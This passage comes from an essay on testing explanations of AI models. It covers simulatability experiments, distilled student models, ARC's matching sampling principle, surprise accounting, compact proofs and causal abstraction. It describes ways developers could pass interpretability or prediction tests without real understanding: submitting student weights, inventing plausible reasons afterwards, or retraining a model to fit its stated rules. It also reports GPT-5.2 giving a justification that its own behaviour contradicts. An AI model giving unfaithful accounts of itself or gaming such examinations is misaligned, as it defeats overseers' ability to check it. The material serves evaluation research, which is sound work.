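$$A(\text{reader trained with explanations})-A(\text{reader trained without them})$$

where $A$ is the share of new inputs on which the reader agrees with the target. What an opaque student could learn by itself is the baseline, so the explanations earn credit only for what they add.

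Pruthi and colleagues tried this on a classifier of film reviews, using explanations that highlighted a tenth of the words in each review. After training on 1,000 reviews, a reader without explanations agreed with the target on 91.5 per cent of new reviews. Highlighting the words that the target's attention mechanism weighted most heavily raised agreement to 93.9 per cent. A trivial code, which marked the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones, lowered agreement to 82.8 per cent. This code would have earned a perfect score in some tests that show explanations to the reader.

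A reader with plenty of data does not need explanations. In a question-answering experiment, explanations added 7.9 points when the reader had 250 training examples, 2.9 points when it had 4,000, and nothing when it had 16,000. An examiner who uses this method must therefore limit the number of examples the reader gets.

A forecaster could also cheat by submitting the target's weights, or the student's, as the explanation. An AI reader could then load and run them. Pruthi and colleagues guard against this by accepting only explanations that people can understand, such as highlighted passages, and by using readers whose architecture differs from the target's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reader shares the target's architecture and sees explanations during the test. These explanations can only point to parts of the input, because free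 text might leak the answer.

### Whether explanations help readers predict

Several experiments in 2026 tested explanations that language models gave of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each target model made a binary judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A reader then predicted the target's answer to a second case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. Five language models served as readers, and the test contained 7,000 pairs of cases.

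Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removed:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, this "normalized simulatability gain" is 30 per cent, because the rise removes 6 of the 20 points of error. The 18 targets scored between 11 and 37 per cent, which corresponds to 4 to 11 points of accuracy. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because targets do not always give the same answer twice. The target Qwen3-32B scored 36 per cent, but even a reader who always knew its most likely answer could have reached only 78 per cent.

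Some explanations made predictions worse. Between about 6 and 15 per cent, depending on the target, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the experimenters swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

How much an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers depends heavily on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions about short passages, then had GPT-5-mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

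| Explanation of the first answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or word fragment | −1.1 to 0.6 |

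Step-by-step reasoning showed no advantage in another experiment by the same researchers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes/no general-knowledge questions and found that justifications written after the answer helped AI readers slightly more. The average gain was about 15 points for a strong reader and 30 for a weak one.

That experiment also included 28 human readers, who benefited far less. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe a participant who read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. They use the case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon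 a correct prediction. The AI reader made the same prediction as the human only about 60 per cent of the time, so an AI reader's score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the explanation.

Earlier results with people were no better. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 online workers 40 film reviews with highlighted words and asked them to predict the target's verdict on 20 more. The group shown randomly highlighted words got 75 per cent right, while the groups shown real explanations got 68 and 69 per cent, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five methods of explanation and found that only two clearly helped people, each in one type of test.

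AI readers allow much larger experiments, but they may ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models of up to 15 billion parameters predict how text classifiers would label new passages. They chose test passages so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50 per cent. Readers given no explanation, only the names of the possible labels, scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

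These readers acted as surrogates, solving the task themselves and giving answers that happened to resemble the target's. Subtracting the score readers get without explanations removes the forecaster's credit for this, but an accurate explanation may then score close to zero because the reader did not use it.

Replacing the labels with names such as "Class_1" forces the reader to look at the explanation, but it reintroduces leakage. The best-scoring explanation in that condition revealed which profession each class stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation like this as a control, using several readers, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks where the target makes many errors. Their results may not hold for larger readers or ones that reason before answering.

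### Reasons invented after the prediction

A forecaster with an opaque student can take its answers and invent reasons for them. Suppose the target refuses requests about dangerous substances only when they ask for a quantity. The forecaster looks through the student's predictions and writes that the target refuses any request that names a dangerous substance. A reader who uses this explanation to predict the response to "How should I keep bleach away from children?" will expect a refusal. The target answers, and the error counts against the forecaster.

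Fresh questions expose an invented reason only where it leads a reader to predict something different from what the target does. If the forecaster's invented rule agrees with the real one on 85 per cent of ordinary requests, a reader who applies it to ordinary requests will score 85 per cent, but would score zero on requests where the two rules disagree. The examiner can look for such requests by changing one feature at a time, such as by keeping the substance and removing the quantity, but may not think of the feature that matters.

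A result from Mayne and colleagues suggests that invented reasons can do nearly as well as a target's own. They replaced each target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question but had no information about how the target decided.

| Target family | Gain with the target's explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
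| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The outside explanations gave between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remainder, which they take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. The size of the overlap matters more for a prediction test, because a forecaster who has only the target's answer, whether from a student or from the target, could probably write a sensible justification and earn most of the available score. Hong and Roth found a smaller overlap with step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama, and an average of 18.2 for the other two models.

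Both experiments used follow-up questions close to the original and familiar tasks, where different models probably rely on similar considerations. Invented reasons should do worse when the target behaves oddly, which is also when a safety examiner most needs an explanation.

A more careful forecaster could use the student to test explanations before submitting one. The forecaster would write a hundred candidate explanations, give each to a practice reader, compare the reader's predictions with the student's on thousands of requests, and submit the explanation that produced the closest match. This wouldn't require running the target again. If the student is accurate on the examiner's questions, the chosen explanation should be fairly accurate too.

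This is not simply cheating, because the reader gets a usable description of the target's behaviour, although it has the student's blind spots.

### Grading the reasoning

Underestimating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers could then protect themselves by overestimating everything. To counter this, Chan suggested that a judge could grade the forecaster's reasoning as well as the predictions, so that an estimate based on faulty or vague reasoning would get a lower grade than the same estimate with good reasoning. Chan also suggested looking for consistent overestimation across several tests.

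Grading explanations would catch a forecaster who could only say that a student model had predicted the answer. It is less reliable against invented reasons, which can be specific and free of obvious mistakes. When Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations, the ratings depended most on whether the explanation gave away the answer, and were not clearly related to the score that adjusts for this leakage. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

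Expert judges would probably do better than online workers, especially if they checked facts instead of giving an overall impression. They could repeat an experiment that the forecaster cites, or check whether the prediction follows from the stated reasons. At five minutes each, checking 10,000 predictions would take more than 800 hours, while a random sample of 100 would take about eight. The forecaster would have to submit reasons for all 10,000 before learning which ones the judge would read. A judge could also act as a reader by applying the forecaster's reasoning to a new case and seeing whether it gives the right answer.

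### Allowing only transparent students

As a compromise, an examiner could accept students but only in a form that people can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a short program. The forecaster could still produce one by distillation, perhaps from a larger opaque student, without understanding the target beforehand. The difference is that the forecaster and the examiner could both read the result. (Páez argues that such models can give people a practical understanding of an opaque one.)

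Researchers already enforce limits of this kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) restricts the depth of its decision trees, tests a method that finds provably minimal trees, and uses symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas. There is no general rule for how large a tree can be before people lose track of it, and Páez thinks only user studies can settle this. If the explanation is a program, the limit would also have to cover any data file it reads, because otherwise the forecaster could put an opaque student's weights in the file.

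Readable surrogates usually lose some fidelity, and the amount varies widely. Eshbaugh's linear formulas matched one network much more closely than another. An opaque student might therefore reach a 90 per cent pass mark that a readable one misses. The examiner could set a lower pass mark for readable submissions, accepting more errors in exchange for knowing what the predictions are based on.

Short written rules can be very accurate. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a language model to describe in two or three sentences how it handled a type of request, such as requests that elicit hate speech. They then trained it, rewarding rules that a panel of language models judged to match its behaviour. A separate auditor model that read the rules predicted refusals on new requests with 36 per cent accuracy before this training and 92 per cent after it, close to the imagined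 refusal student's 95 per cent.

The same method works in reverse, by training the model to follow its stated rules. This cut its failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. A developer could therefore pass a test of written rules by changing the target model to fit them.

A readable form is of little use if people cannot tell what its parts mean. Páez notes that many machine-learning systems use input features with no recognisable meaning, which rules out a surrogate of this kind. A tree that splits on whether activation 812 exceeds 0.3 is simple, but a reader cannot apply it to a request or tell what the target is responding to. Familiar features can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may make vaccination appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

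Rules for predicting a chatbot's behaviour are hard to write because its raw inputs are words, while a useful rule probably needs broader ideas. "The target refuses requests that show harmful intent" is short and easy to understand, but the reader has to decide which requests show harmful intent and may judge them differently from the target. If the forecaster supplies a trained classifier to make that decision, most of the prediction happens inside another opaque model. An examiner could instead have several people apply the rule separately to the same 200 requests. If they often disagreed, the rule would be too vague to count as a prediction. If they agreed with one another but not with the target, the rule would be clear but wrong.

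## Standards based on deduction, description length and proof

Researchers at ARC, which ran the estimation contest, think a full explanation of a network may be as long as the network itself and just as hard for people to follow. They therefore want an algorithm, rather than a person, to read the explanation and work out how the target behaves. This makes a student harder to exclude, because an algorithm can read a student's weights too. Any standard that excludes students has to depend on how the explanation connects to the target's own weights.

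### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if the rate is too low to show up in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Finding such an output by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows how the detector works, and knows that the conditions are independent, can estimate each rate separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

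The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that deduction from structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the output of a target with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, for example 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. An estimator $G$ tries to find the average output over random inputs, $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$. It receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ of the target and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In ARC's first version, every network design has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation, that together meet these conditions at every tolerance:

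- The explanation is no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, or $|\pi|\le O(|\theta|)$.
- Up to a constant factor, the estimator takes no longer than running the target on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
- The squared error is no larger than sampling would give with that many runs, so $(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)])^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
- The estimator is mechanistic.

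With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for instance, the estimator has time for about 100 runs, and its squared error can be at most a hundredth of the variance of the target's outputs.

ARC found a flaw in this version. The explanation could simply contain the answer, and the estimator could read it and return it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The explanation has to serve for all contexts, and the estimator must be accurate on average over randomly chosen ones:

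$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

For a chatbot, the context might be the developer's standing instructions and the remainder a user's request. Storing a single number no longer helps, because a 100-bit context would require about $10^{30}$ stored answers, far more than the length limit allows. ARC does not ask for accuracy in every context, because a context could contain an arbitrary program, and no explanation written in advance could cover the worst cases.

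### What "mechanistic" means

Ordinary sampling meets the length, time and error conditions because ARC set them at the level that sampling achieves. Only the requirement to be mechanistic rules it out, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator finds the reason for the average output by deducing it from the target's structure, whereas sampling shows only that some reason must exist.

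In an example from ARC, a crude explanation implies that the target's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the target on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, which is almost zero for large $n$, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the target really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator is not allowed to answer 1 until it has that explanation.

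In a 2026 post on its research, ARC gives its usual working definition as a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, any part of it, and any object built from it, however complicated. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine closely, provided it does not generalise from them.

### A student submitted as the explanation

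A forecaster could submit a student's weights as the explanation $\pi$. The argument below is an inference from ARC's conditions, not a result from ARC.

The student in the worked example has 500 million parameters and the target has 70 billion, so the explanation is 140 times shorter than the weights and easily meets the length condition. For the time condition, the estimator can run the student on about $140/\varepsilon^2$ inputs in the time that sampling would take to run the target $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The student can also handle random contexts because, unlike a stored number, it can produce an answer for any context.

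Whether the student meets the error condition depends on the tolerance. Take the refusal student from earlier, which correctly predicts 95 per cent of refusals and 95 per cent of answers. Suppose the target refuses 30 per cent of requests in half of the contexts and 70 per cent in the others. If the student's error rates are the same everywhere, its estimates will be 32 and 68 per cent, so it is always off by 2 percentage points. The condition becomes

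$$0.02^2+\frac{0.218\,\varepsilon^2}{140}\le 0.21\,\varepsilon^2$$

where 0.21 is the variance of the target's refusals within a context and 0.218 is that of the student's. This holds when $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.044. The student therefore matches sampling as long as sampling gets no more than about 520 runs per context. With 10,000 runs, sampling would typically be off by less than half a percentage point, while the student would still be off by 2.

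The principle covers every tolerance, so the student alone does not satisfy it. But the estimator also has the target's weights, and it could use the student at loose tolerances and sample the target at tight ones. This combination meets the length, time and error conditions at every tolerance, and only the word "mechanistic" excludes it.

ARC's working definition seems to exclude distilled student models. A student learns from a sample of the target's outputs, so anyone who relies on it assumes that the target will behave the same way on other inputs. Averaging the student's own outputs over a sample violates the definition a second time.

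However, a student can also come from deduction. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, trained a student to imitate a network with random weights without running inputs through either network. They used the two sets of weights to estimate how much the outputs would differ on average, then adjusted the student's weights to reduce that estimate. This "mechanistic distillation" did not outperform ordinary training. But it shows that an examiner cannot tell from a student's weights whether the student came from deduction, since a forecaster might reach similar weights by either method. The examiner would need a record of how the forecaster fitted the student, and would then have to decide whether that method counts as deduction, a term nobody has defined exactly.

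Another difficulty is that ARC doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. This makes sense for ARC's purpose. In a variant called "train and explain", an explaining algorithm watches the target's training and writes the explanation as the weights take shape. Under ARC's principle, the estimates should be accurate on average over the random choices in training. ARC also describes a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. The explaining algorithm can observe this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without proof. In a prediction test, the forecaster wants to pass, so an examiner has less reason to trust an explanation that comes with a student and an assurance that the student is faithful.

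The variant allows the explaining algorithm about as much time as training took, so it would not exclude a student. If the target had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, its training would have taken about 4,000 times the $1.43\times10^{20}$ FLOP used to fit the student. ARC would watch the training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a practical amount of time than from its inputs and outputs. If a developer scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the weights alone would be hopeless.

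### Surprise accounting

ARC has a second way to judge an explanation, which gives a definite point at which understanding is complete. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin landing heads has one. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the total is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

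The explanation adds surprise whenever it relies on something in the network that could easily have been different. The rest of the total surprise comes from whatever is still unlikely given the explanation.

The post applies this to a circuit of logic gates with eight yes/no inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin flip, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so for any input, one of them outputs TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 bits of checks on the gates and leaves nothing unexplained.

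A student of this circuit could be the single constant TRUE. It would have perfect fidelity and be extremely short, so it would do very well on a measure of compression like Wilkenfeld's. But it makes no use of the gates, so the circuit's agreement with it on all 256 inputs remains a 256-bit coincidence. Under surprise accounting, an explanation must show why the target's own parts produce the behaviour, which an accurate summary of the behaviour does not do.

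However, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if a network has memorised a list of facts and no other account has lower total surprise.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Networks in one family read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second largest. The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to pick the smaller. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

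The network picks a position according to the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC added up the surprise of the facts it had to check:

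| Fact about the network | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of four parameters is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The coefficients match to about 1 part in $2^{11}$ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last row of checks also predicts the error rate. A mismatch of 1 part in $2^{11}$ puts the network's dividing line slightly off the correct one, and the region between the two lines covers about $1/(2\pi\times2^{11})$ of the plane, or one part in 13,000. That is very close to the measured rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of runs to find by sampling.

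ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It thinks 40 bits is plausibly the right amount here, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The same region-by-region method would fail on deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the information in the weights. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of regions, and it believes it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of that network.

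### A transparent model that ARC does not accept

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 internal neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found that several neurons keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases with one recent number left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

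ARC's researchers took this idea further and built a network by hand with 22 internal neurons, which computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99 per cent of the time, and they know what it does and why. They still do not claim to understand the trained network. They analysed only five of its 16 neurons in this way, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. They matched few of its neurons to those in the handmade network, did not deal with the errors in their approximations, and could not use what they had learned to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

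The handmade network would nevertheless pass many prediction tests. It is right on 99 per cent of inputs and the trained network is right on 95.3 per cent of the same inputs, so the two must agree on at least 94.3 per cent. A forecaster could therefore submit the handmade network's answers as predictions and clear a 90 per cent pass mark. But the handmade network is wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs, while the trained network is wrong on 4.7 per cent, so the forecaster would fail to predict at least 3.7 percentage points' worth, or nearly four-fifths, of the trained network's mistakes. A rule that accepted any readable student would accept this one, although it describes a good way to do the task and reveals little about how the target fails at it.

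### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard, under which the forecaster must prove a lower limit on the target's performance from its weights. The proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true performance, whatever the weights are:

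$$C(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{score of }M_\theta\text{ on }x\big]$$

Anyone can check the result by reading the argument and running the program. The researchers measure the proof's length by the compute the program uses. Useful proofs lie between two extremes. A program that always returns zero uses very little compute but proves nothing useful. One that runs the target on every possible input gives the exact answer without requiring any insight, but it uses the most compute.

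They tested the idea on 151 small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. They wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this account to different degrees. The table shows averages for some of them, with FLOP and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

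| Proof | FLOP | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| "Cubic" proof | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| "Sub-cubic" proof | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them.

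The cubic proof uses the way attention averages its inputs. If a network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied lists built from them. Checking the simpler lists takes about four million times less compute than checking every list. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends mostly on a number's size. They group similar cases and assume the worst case in each group, which saves compute but weakens the bound. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds for networks that fitted the simple account of attention more closely.

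A student can't replace such a proof. If $S$ is a student of the target $M$, then

$$\text{accuracy}(M)\ge\text{accuracy}(S)-\Pr[M\neq S]$$

Proving something about a small student may be easy, but the forecaster also has to prove an upper limit on how often the student and the target disagree. That proof requires reasoning about the target's weights, and high fidelity on a sample of inputs is not a substitute for it.

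A compute cap also works better here than in a prediction test. A cap of $2^{30}$ FLOP on the proof would rule out running every input but allow the cubic proof. The examiner would not need to count the compute used for fitting, because a proof's validity does not depend on how the forecaster found it. The forecaster could use opaque students to search for a proof. A proof is still better evidence about the target than about the developer's knowledge, because it might come from an AI system whose owner does not understand the proof.

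Proofs can also reveal that a plausible explanation is wrong or incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), researchers trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects and tested two explanations of how they do it. Under one explanation, a simplified version of each network performed well, but the researchers could not show that the real network stayed close enough to the simplified one, so the accuracy they could guarantee was trivial in every case. The other explanation gave useful bounds for some networks. Its failures on the others pointed to parts of the network that the researchers did not yet understand.

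The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues replaced the product of several matrices with a simple approximation, the error was small. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless. In practice the errors mostly do not combine that way, but there may be no short proof of this. For this reason ARC, which funded the work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks and prefers to assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC reports that an explanation based on this assumption, applied to the same small transformers, gave estimates much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds were, though without a guarantee.

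### Causal tests and their own loophole

Other tests check an explanation by editing the target's internal activity. In causal scrubbing, the examiner substitutes activity from other inputs in the parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the target still behaves the same way, the explanation passes.

Hubinger objected in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that this shows only that the parts named in the explanation are sufficient, not that they are all necessary. A forecaster could claim that the whole network is relevant to every behaviour. The examiner would then have nothing to replace, so the behaviour would not change and the explanation would pass despite being uninformative. A commenter reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was experimenting with penalising larger explanations and letting an adversary restore supposedly irrelevant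 parts to see whether the predictions changed.

Causal abstraction, a related method, has a loophole closer to the one that students create. The forecaster explains the target by claiming that it carries out a simple algorithm. A function called the alignment map translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. As in activation patching, the examiner copies a variable's value from one run into another, then checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

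Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task will then match any network that solves it. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input and that some setting of each layer can produce any output.

Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, a case outside the theorem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The researchers trained a flexible map, itself a neural network, to match a simple algorithm for this task to language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The match was perfect on new examples even when the models were untrained, with random weights. On another task,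 using a small network with random weights, the most flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy.

In these cases, the map performed the computation that the explanation attributed to the target, much as an opaque student makes the predictions credited to the forecaster. However, Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. For one of their algorithms, the trained maps stayed at around 50 per cent.

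An examiner can restrict the map to linear functions. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the largest language model had finished training. The restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, and Boix-Adserà's method for extracting decision trees makes the same assumption. A linear map may miss anything a network represents in another way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

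### How far the standards reach

ARC's principle already holds in some cases for networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues developed a method that, like 504aldo's contest entry, carries summary statistics of the activity from layer to layer. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, they proved that the method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, while sampling takes $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. On networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the compute sampling needed.

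The method's advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much compute as $N$ runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30 per cent.

According to ARC, statistics that are negligible in a random network can become important in a trained one, so the estimator would need an explanation that identifies them. ARC has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights, but has not solved even that case. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

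Researchers have also tried to extend compact proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound part of a network that adds numbers on a clock face, in time proportional to its number of parameters, without checking every input. Until recently, researchers had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, a trained tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. The resulting bounds loosen when several features share a neuron.

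The table gives examples of what each standard has achieved.

| Standard | Networks on which it has worked | Present limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sampling, random weights | About 330,000 parameters | Networks whose depth grows with their width |
| Matching sampling, trained weights | 32 parameters, roughly | The 432-parameter network |
| Full understanding by surprise accounting | 10 parameters, and probably 32 | The 432-parameter network |
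| Compact proofs | One-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters | Errors that accumulate in larger networks |
| Causal abstraction | Language models with up to 410 million parameters | A flexible map can match a network that cannot do the task |

The 70-billion-parameter target in the worked example is about two billion times larger than the largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less understands. An examiner who required a full explanation or a useful proof for a model of that size would therefore fail every developer, whether or not they used a distilled student. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to predict how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems, and that the only way to find out is to run it. The director thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, but puts the chance that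 finding them is not much harder than training the network at less than even. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will know within six to twelve months.
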